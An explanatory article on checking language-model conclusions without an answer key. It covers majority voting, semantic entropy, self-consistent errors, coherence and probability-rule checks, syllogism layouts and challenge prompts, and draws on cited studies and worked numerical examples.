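# Self-consistency and syllogism-style checks on language model conclusions

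## What does it mean to check a model's conclusion, and what kinds of check are there?

A large language model is a program that answers questions by writing text, and its wrong answers often read just like its right ones. Self-consistency and syllogism-style checks test these answers using little more than the model itself. A user can ask the model the same question many times and compare the replies, or ask related questions whose answers must not contradict each other. The user can also have the model lay out its conclusion as premises and an inference, or ask for arguments against the conclusion and see whether it holds up.

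People want such checks because most questions come without an answer key. Researchers have the right answers to a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and can simply mark the model's work. Someone who asks whether a letter reached a supplier in time has no answer to compare against. Sometimes an outside signal can serve instead, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or a document found by a search. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes revision that uses such signals from revision that relies only on the model's own knowledge. A model that repairs its code after a crash has not shown that it can recognise its own mistakes. Without an outside signal, a checker can compare an answer only with other answers, the rules of logic and any text that came with the question, so it misses an error that conflicts with none of them.

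### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same question can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but the output of commercial services still varies in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers,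 which slightly changes the sums.

Two samples from a model are two draws from the same distribution. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95 per cent of the time, most of twenty samples will contain that answer, and drawing a thousand makes a wrong majority even more likely.

Most current systems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write long chains of thought and revisit earlier steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems have become mainstream since January 2025, and they generate and compare several answers within the chain of thought before giving a final one. The model may therefore have done a good deal of checking before the user reads anything. An outside check then has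 to find the mistakes that this comparison missed, and there is no reason to expect those to be easy to find.

### Premises, validity and soundness

A conclusion can be wrong because the reasoning is bad or because a premise, a statement the reasoning starts from, is false. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an inference as valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true.

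A valid argument can have false premises, because validity requires only that the conclusion follow from them. The encyclopedia gives the example of arguing that all toasters can travel in time because all toasters are gold and everything gold can travel in time. An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. One example is the argument that John Paul II was a pope because popes live at the Vatican and he lived there. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a Vatican gardener could live there too without being a pope.

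A syllogism draws a conclusion from a general statement, called the major premise, and a particular one, called the minor premise. *SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for making language models reason this way, gives the classic example: all human beings will die, Socrates is a human being, so Socrates will die. Aristotle counted only valid inferences as syllogisms, but modern usage allows invalid ones too (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle's Logic*). Legal arguments fit the pattern well, with the rule of law as the major premise, the facts of the case as the minor premise, and the judgment as the conclusion.

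### One late notice, four checks

An invented contract requires a buyer who wants to complain about goods to give notice within 30 days of dispatch. The goods left the seller on 20 February, in a non-leap year, and arrived on 1 March. The buyer gave notice on 28 March. A user asks a model whether the notice was in time. The model misreads "dispatch" as "delivery", counts 27 days and answers yes. The buyer actually gave notice 36 days after dispatch, which was six days late.

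As a syllogism, the model's argument runs:

- General premise: notice within 30 days of delivery is in time.
- Particular premise: this notice came 27 days after delivery.
- Conclusion: this notice was in time.

The argument is valid and its particular premise is true, but its general premise is false because the contract counts from dispatch, so the argument is unsound. An unsound argument can still reach a true conclusion. If the buyer had given notice on 10 March, 18 days after dispatch and nine after delivery, the same misreading would have led to the right answer. A checker who spotted the misreading would then have found a real flaw in the argument but no reason to change the answer.

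Voting, which is what researchers usually mean by self-consistency, is the simplest check to run. The user samples several answers to one question and keeps the most frequent. Suppose that, out of twenty samples, eighteen chains of thought count 27 days from delivery and conclude that the notice was in time. The other two also start from delivery but miscount, get 31 days and conclude that it was late. The wrong answer wins eighteen to two, and the vote discards the two replies that were right by accident. In tests, voting often beats a single sample because slips such as miscounts tend to lead to different wrong answers, while correct samples agree. But if the model gives "delivery" a high probability in this kind of clause, every sample may repeat the same misreading. This produces a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that a model gives on every sample.

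Instead of repeating the question, the user can ask related ones, such as when the 30 days began, what the last day for notice was, and whether the notice of 28 March was late. The answers should be coherent, meaning that a model's answers to different but related questions don't contradict each other. (Some writers also call this consistency, which invites confusion with voting.) Suppose the model reads the clause correctly when asked about the starting day and answers 20 February. The last day was then 22 March, so notice on 28 March was late. If the model also answers that the notice was in time, the contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it does not show which. But if the model misreads the clause every time, it will give coherent answers that are all false, namely that the period began on 1 March, that the last day was 31 March and that the notice was in time.

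Laying out the inference means writing the conclusion as a syllogism, or as a longer chain of steps, so that a checker can judge each step. A step check judges whether one step follows from the premises it cites. Here the step does follow, and a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas entail or contradict each other, would confirm it, so the misreading goes undetected. But the layout also puts "within 30 days of delivery" on its own line. A person who compares that line with the contract, or a fresh call to the model asked to do the same, has a fair chance of seeing the wrong word, which is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

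The user can also challenge the conclusion. A challenge prompt doubts the model's answer, denies it or argues against it, whereas a review prompt neutrally asks for the earlier answer to be examined. Researchers often call challenges adversarial, meaning that the checker is instructed to refute the conclusion, not that an attacker is feeding the system doctored input, as the word suggests in computer security. A checker that must argue that the notice was late has to look for a reading of the clause on which 28 March is too late, and so it finds the word "dispatch". Twenty more attempts at the original question might never consider that word. But the checker gets the same instructions when the answer is right. If the contract had said "delivery", a checker could still have written a plausible paragraph on why time should run from dispatch, and the model might have abandoned a correct answer.

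### What a check gains and what it costs

A flip is the change of a right answer to a wrong one after a review or a challenge. A recovery is the change of a wrong answer to the right one. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the check, *f* the share of right answers that flip and *r* the share of wrong answers that recover. Out of all answers, the check then loses *af* and gains (1 − *a*)*r*, so that

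change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*

and the check helps only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *f*). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, both use this formula, with other names for the two rates. Reitich points out that it is exact accounting and makes no empirical claim: whoever has the before-and-after counts can always split the change this way. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated a model's capacity to keep right answers from its capacity to fix wrong ones, and found a trade-off between them when the experimenters changed the prompt.

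Suppose a check flips 10 per cent of right answers to wrong and corrects 30 per cent of wrong ones. By the formula, the threshold is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. On 1,000 questions, a model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy has 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. The check flips 60 and corrects 120, so accuracy rises to 66 per cent. A model that starts at 90 per cent has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The check flips 90 and corrects 30, so accuracy falls to 84 per cent. The same check lowers the stronger model's accuracy because that model has more right answers that can be flipped and fewer wrong ones that can be corrected.

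The standard a check must meet rises quickly as models become more accurate. A check breaks even when its recovery rate equals its flip rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. Reitich calculates that this multiplier is 3 at 75 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, a check that flips more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy overall, even if it recovers every error.

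The threshold is also the accuracy a model approaches if it keeps reviewing its answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards *r*/(*r* + *f*) whatever its starting value. With the invented rates, the weaker model climbs from 60 to 66 to 69.6 per cent and the stronger one falls from 90 to 84 to 80.4, both approaching 75. Yang and colleagues tested the prediction over five rounds of review with eight models and eight datasets, and the measured accuracy followed it closely. More rounds therefore don't make up for a recovery rate that is too low relative to the flip rate.

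The number of right answers can barely change even when many individual answers do. In one of Zhang's runs, on 1,319 school arithmetic problems, a model went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, as 27 wrong answers became right and 31 right answers became wrong.

Estimating the formula's *a*, *f* and *r* requires knowing which answers were right, which is what the check was meant to find out. They therefore have to come from other questions with known answers, and they carry over only as far as those questions resemble the ones being checked. Reitich tested this with arithmetic expressions nested to different depths. Rates from a pooled sample could predict badly when the mix of shallow and deep problems changed, and separate rates for each depth did better on average. If the mix of depths matters that much within arithmetic, there is little reason to trust rates from arithmetic when the question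 is about a contract.

Some checks produce only a verdict of accept or reject, not a new answer. Reitich scores these separately, because a verdict can be wrong even when no answer has changed. A miss is a wrong answer that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects. A checker can avoid every miss by rejecting everything, so neither number means much without the other. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work detected errors at a higher rate than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the right answers, and final accuracy did not rise significantly. Accuracy did not collapse either, because a false alarm lowers it only if the model then changes its answer. Of the 18 right answers that the reviewer rejected, the revising step changed three, all to wrong ones, and returned the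 other 15 unchanged.

Other checks give a score, such as the share of samples that agree, and the user rejects answers that score below a chosen cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score separates right answers from wrong ones across all cut-offs. Google's *roc and auc* describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mistaken answer about the contract, given in eighteen of twenty samples, would score higher than many correct answers to harder questions.

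## Does getting the same answer many times show that it is right?

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting as a way to raise accuracy. The paper also reported that the larger the share of samples behind the winning answer, the more often that answer was right, and suggested treating a small share as a sign that the model is unsure. Many systems now accept an answer because nearly every sample gave it. That works only if wrong answers seldom win large majorities.

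### Taking the vote

The user asks the model to reason step by step and samples several replies at a temperature above 0. A program extracts the final answer from each reply, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far did he travel between them? PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, answered 40 when the software always took the most probable token, because it subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15. Two sampled chains of thought reached the right answer, 25, by different routes, and both count as votes for it. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

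In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B scored 56.5 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, when it gave its single most probable answer, and 74.4 per cent with a vote over 40 samples. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the whole reply, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1 per cent, about the same as a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad replies.

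The program ignores the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by luck counts as much as one reached by a sound argument. For example, PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. In one sample, it wrote that the Georgia city has about 88,000 people and Albany, New York, has about 95,000. Neither figure is quite right, but the answer "no" is correct and counted as a full vote.

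### When a majority beats a single sample

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Out of five samples, the right answer wins if it appears three, four or five times. The probability of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

If each sample is independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer is right 68 per cent of the time with five samples and 85 per cent with 25. If each sample is right 40 per cent of the time, those figures fall to 32 per cent and 15 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, with jurors in place of samples. As the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less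 than half the time.

Going from three samples to five shows why. The extra pair changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both new samples match the minority answer. If each sample has a 0.6 probability of being right, the wrong answer leads two to one 28.8 per cent of the time, and two right samples then overturn it with probability 0.36. The right answer leads two to one 43.2 per cent of the time, and two wrong samples then overturn it with probability 0.16. The extra pair therefore corrects 10.4 per cent of votes and turns 6.9 per cent from right to wrong, so accuracy rises from 64.8 to 68.3 per cent.

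The 0.6 in this calculation is the probability of a correct answer to a single question, which is easy to confuse with accuracy on a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy alone doesn't show whether voting would help. A model that scores 60 per cent on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions might be right on 60 per cent of samples for every question, in which case enough votes would bring its score close to 100 per cent. Or it might answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly every time and the rest wrongly every time, in which case voting would change nothing.

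When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins a vote if it is the most frequent, even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right on only 30 per cent of samples but still wins the vote because its wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70 per cent are split evenly among fourteen wrong answers, each gets 5 per cent and the right answer leads easily. But if one wrong answer gets 35 per cent, it wins instead. With enough samples, a vote returns the model's most probable final answer, whether or not it is correct. More samples therefore improve accuracy only on questions where the right answer is the most probable one, although the guide states that they always improve it.

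### Agreement between answers in free text

Counting is simple when the answers are numbers or option letters. With sentences, "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are the same answer in different words, and a program that compares strings would treat them as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, get round this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. In its simplest version, if *p* is the share of samples in a group, it is

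−Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over all groups. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The method can group answers wrongly, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different dates for a television launch. It also targets only errors that are arbitrary, such as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

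A long passage can mix accurate and inaccurate sentences, so each sentence needs its own score. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 short Wikipedia-style biographies, then generate 20 more versions of each. In one variant of the method, a language model checks whether each new version supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the fraction of versions that don't support it, so a sentence supported by five of the twenty scores 0.75 and is suspect. Human annotators had judged 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate, and the method identified the inaccurate ones better than scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities did. Like voting, the method assumes that a model's outputs contradict each other where they contain invented facts.

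### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the errors for which this assumption fails. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all sixteen answers were wrong and meant the same thing. This test is strict enough to exclude most errors that are merely very common. If a model gives a wrong answer on 90 per cent of samples, like the misreading of the contract in the invented example, fifteen samples will all repeat it only about one time in five.

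They then counted errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. So as these models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors were errors that voting could not correct.

To test how well existing methods detect such errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. Across four models, semantic entropy scored an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones (0.5 is chance). Part of this drop follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. Every sample repeats the error, so a score based on agreement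 can at best rate a right answer equal to it, and rates the right answer lower if even one sample disagrees.

Other signals did better. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored between 0.53 and 0.75, and a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on the kind of question it had trained on. Building such a classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Self-consistent errors also differed between models. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, which is a reason to consider using a second model as a checker. On the remaining questions, Llama could have been right, wrong in another way, or wrong only some of the time.

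### Large majorities on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how often an answer is wrong when almost every sample agrees on it. It uses 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants sampled each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

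In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding examined, agreement was positively but loosely correlated with correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relation). The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on GPQA and had the weakest correlation there. At least 80 per cent of the samples agreed in 77 per cent of its entries (an entry is one participant's 50 samples on one question). The majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of these high-agreement entries and 52 per cent of all entries, so a large majority lowered the chance of error by only about four percentage points.

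Splitting the figures by correctness shows why. They imply that about 83 per cent of GPT-4.1's right majority answers reached the 80 per cent mark, as did about 71 per cent of its wrong ones. Because wrong answers reached the mark almost as often as right ones, reaching it is weak evidence either way. The mid-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, got slightly more of the same questions right, and its answers were less uniform. About 76 per cent of its right majority answers and 47 per cent of its wrong ones reached the mark, so its large majorities were more informative.

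Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that the smaller model's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35 per cent of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56 per cent. Both models chose option D less often than they should have, regardless of its text. A user with a multiple-choice question can easily run this test to detect a type of false agreement that repeating the question in a fixed order would never reveal.

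Ding's data have weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded which version of each model had answered, and some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make a correct model look confidently mistaken. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions and recorded the model versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mid-sized model's (89 against 82 per cent agreement on average), but each model was right on 48 per cent of the questions. A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples per question, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, but 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, against 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

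Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once a consensus had formed needed about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no more errors in the final vote. This saves money, but the early consensus only predicts the result of the full vote, which may be wrong.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models for every question in GPQA Diamond, then compared the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples with that of a single sample on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy still rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

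Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Before the vote, accuracy on a question is the probability that a single sample is right. A large vote pushes that probability towards 0 if some wrong answer is more frequent than the right one, and towards 100 per cent if the right answer is the most frequent. Suppose that on six out of ten questions, 25 per cent of samples are right and a wrong answer is more frequent, while on the other four, 55 per cent are right. A single sample is then right 37 per cent of the time on average. With enough samples, voting brings accuracy to nearly 0 on the six questions and nearly 100 per cent on the four, so the average rises to about 40 per cent.

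With four options, the possible gains are also larger than the possible losses. A question can lose accuracy only if the right answer trails another answer. The right answer then has less than half the samples, so the loss is under 50 points. A question can gain accuracy only if the right answer leads, which takes more than a quarter of the samples, so the gain can approach 75 points. Bahuguna's measurements fit these limits. The largest losses for the two models were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

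Voting did less harm on these questions than "hurt" suggests, because the model was already usually wrong on most of them, and the vote removed its occasional correct answers. Voting still gave the better average score, but on a single hard question it may make the answer less likely to be right.

As a remedy, Bahuguna tried voting over 64 samples only when fewer than 75 per cent of an initial eight gave the same answer. Otherwise, the rule accepted the most frequent answer among the eight. Accuracy stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point of always voting over 64. The rule relied on agreement, which was a weak sign that an answer was right. When at least 75 per cent of all samples agreed, Qwen's most frequent answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than when its samples were most divided. Llama's accuracy on these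 questions was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the Qwen result is stronger evidence.

### What reasoning does to the spread of errors

Bahuguna's main experiment included no reasoning models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how reasoning affects agreement in Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Both modes use the same parameters, whereas a reasoning model and a separate ordinary model usually also differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways, with eight samples per question on five benchmarks.

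The study measures how far the wrong answers to a question coincide. Suppose that *n* samples are wrong and that *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*. The collision index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

summed over the different wrong answers. It is the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from the *n*, give the same answer. Take four wrong samples. If three of them answer 12 and one answers 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. If all four answer 12, it is 1, and if they give four different answers, it is 0. Two samples with 12 and two with 15 give one third. Right answers don't enter the calculation, so a model can become more accurate while its index rises.

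The index rose in all ten comparisons when Althoubi switched reasoning on. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics benchmarks with open answers, and MMLU-Pro has ten options per question.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
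| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the index would rise in all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. But the comparisons involve only two sizes of one model family, so they are not fully independent, and several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance. The results may also be biased, because the model gets fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, and those may simply be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. This left too few questions for one comparison, and the index rose in the other nine.

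On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for models both with and without reasoning, even though more concentrated errors should make voting less effective. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models in the study, including both Qwen3 models with reasoning on, and by 3.5 points for the four without. The reasoning models gained fewer points because they had far fewer errors left to correct.

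Althoubi attributes this result to two effects that offset each other. Errors that coincide are harder to outvote, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which wrong answers could decide the vote. When the same Qwen3 models reasoned, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 per cent to 13.6 per cent on average. On such questions, the right answer seemed to win the vote less often for reasoning models (9.8 against 14.4 per cent across all eight models), but there were too few of them to be sure.

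Agreement remained a fairly good guide to correctness in these tests. Its AUROC for the two Qwen3 models was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500 and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the other four benchmarks combined, and in each case it was a little lower with reasoning on. These figures look much better than Ding's, partly because any such score can more easily separate right answers from wrong ones when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Multiple choice also limits AUROC, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, got 38.6 per cent of GPQA right. If it could answer some questions and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, it could answer about 18 per cent of the questions, and more than half its right answers were lucky guesses. No score computed from its own output could then be expected to have an AUROC above about 0.73, and agreement's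 was 0.61.

### Giving confident samples more weight

If a wrong answer leads five votes to three, giving the three correct samples more weight could make the right answer win. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods, based on signals such as token probabilities, reply length and the number of hedging words like "maybe", on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over a plain count after Althoubi corrected for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56 per cent of cases. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer itself tended to go with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong ones when it was on.

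Bahuguna's measurements suggest why the probability of the answer helps so little. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave the option letter it wrote more than 700 million times the probability of the next most likely one. This is probably because the chain of thought has already reached an answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter is nearly certain whichever answer that is. Across different questions, high certainty was slightly more common among right samples than wrong ones. But a weighted vote has to choose between samples that disagree on the same question, and among those Bahuguna found no detectable difference.

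*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) investigates two obstacles to improving on the majority vote. One is that no way of choosing among the samples can recover the right answer if none of them contains it, as in a self-consistent error. Althoubi tested only weighted votes over eight samples, so methods that discard doubtful samples could do better when the right answer is present.

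### Voting on stronger models

A model that already gets nearly everything right cannot gain the 18 points that PaLM-540B gained in 2022. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 per cent on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2 per cent with three and 99.6 per cent with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. With twenty samples, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Loo tested that model on 250 of these questions, so the gain was one more right answer. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond fifteen samples, but Loo had a second call to a model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting answers, which may have caused the decline.

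Voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but it cut the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, removing four fifths of the errors. PaLM-540B's vote on GSM8K removed about two fifths. On a benchmark of 500 problems, though, Gemini's gain is at most ten errors reduced to two, too few to show that voting works better on strong models. It does show that voting can still catch errors when the gain in percentage points is small. Whether removing these errors justifies fifteen times the cost depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for the user.

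Most of the evidence that agreement among answers is misleading comes from models well behind the best of late 2026. Tan and colleagues used 2024 models with up to 72 billion parameters, Bahuguna's two models have 7 and 8 billion, and Althoubi's have between 7 and 32 billion. Ding's main data come from GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The error rates they report, such as 48 per cent of high-agreement answers being wrong, depend heavily on how hard the questions were for the model and shouldn't be assumed to hold for stronger systems.

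The problem has appeared in stronger models. Bahuguna cites another 2026 paper, by Zhang and colleagues, on financial questions that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly about nine times in ten. Zhang and colleagues tested consistency by rewording each question without changing its meaning, instead of sampling the same wording again. Sixty per cent of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and most of those were identical in every version. In 1,000 such questions there would be about 100 errors, 60 of them highly consistent. Even if all 900 right answers were just as consistent, 60 of the 960 consistent answers, or about 6 per cent, would be wrong. Accepting only consistent answers would therefore remove, at best, less than half of the original 10 per cent risk of error.

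## What do contradictions between related answers reveal?

Asking a model related questions can prove that it has made a mistake, whereas repeating one question only shows how stable the answer is. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. We can tell without an answer key that at least one of these answers is wrong, because they contradict each other.

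### Contradiction as proof of an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. The tester picks a rule that true answers must obey and looks for cases where the model's answers break it. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If the forecaster gives only 40 per cent for the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. To find this error, the tester has to know how the tournament works but not how good Argentina is.

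Contradictions also set a minimum on the number of errors. Suppose a user gives a model 100 claims, each paired with its exact opposite, and the model accepts both statements in 20 of the pairs. One statement in each pair is false, so those 20 pairs contain exactly 20 errors. (If two models both accept both statements in the same 20 pairs, they share at least 20 errors.) The other 80 pairs could contain anywhere from 0 to 160 errors, because the model may have accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which is two errors without a contradiction. In the invented contract dispute, a model makes both errors if it says the late notice was in time and denies that it was late.

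### Rules for probabilities

When the answers are probabilities, they must obey the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such rules. Here are four, each with invented forecasts about a bill that break it. P(A) is the probability the model gives A.

| Relation | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that the bill passes, 60% that it doesn't |
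| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same probability | 60% for one wording, 50% for the other |
| If A then B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 30% that it passes by June, 20% that it passes by December |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% that it passes, 40% that a court strikes it down if it passes, 30% that both happen |

A trader could make money from a forecaster that breaks these rules and is willing to bet on its own numbers. Suppose it gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 per cent chance of winning the same presidential election. The trader sells it two contracts for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

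Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee in one standard type of market. If the forecaster gives a claim probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, this profit is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The negation test scores a pair of forecasts, one for a claim and one for its opposite. The score is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 100 per cent and about 0.04 when both are 60 per cent. Forecasts of 50 and 60 per cent score 0.01, while forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent score 0.06, although both pairs miss 100 per cent by ten points. The second pair scores higher because 89 per cent for the claim implies 11 per cent for its opposite, which is eleven times the 1 per cent forecast. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on more than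 half of the pairs.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues chose three tasks in which individual answers are hard to grade. For one of them, they had Leela Chess Zero rate chess positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Leela is a chess program, not a language model, and plays better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Yet in about 180 of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the ratings must be badly wrong, although no human could reliably rate positions better than Leela.

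These failures were rare, and when Leela examined eight times as many continuations, their number fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions where the ratings diverged found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling did. Few failures on randomly chosen questions may therefore be weak evidence of consistency on the questions that matter.

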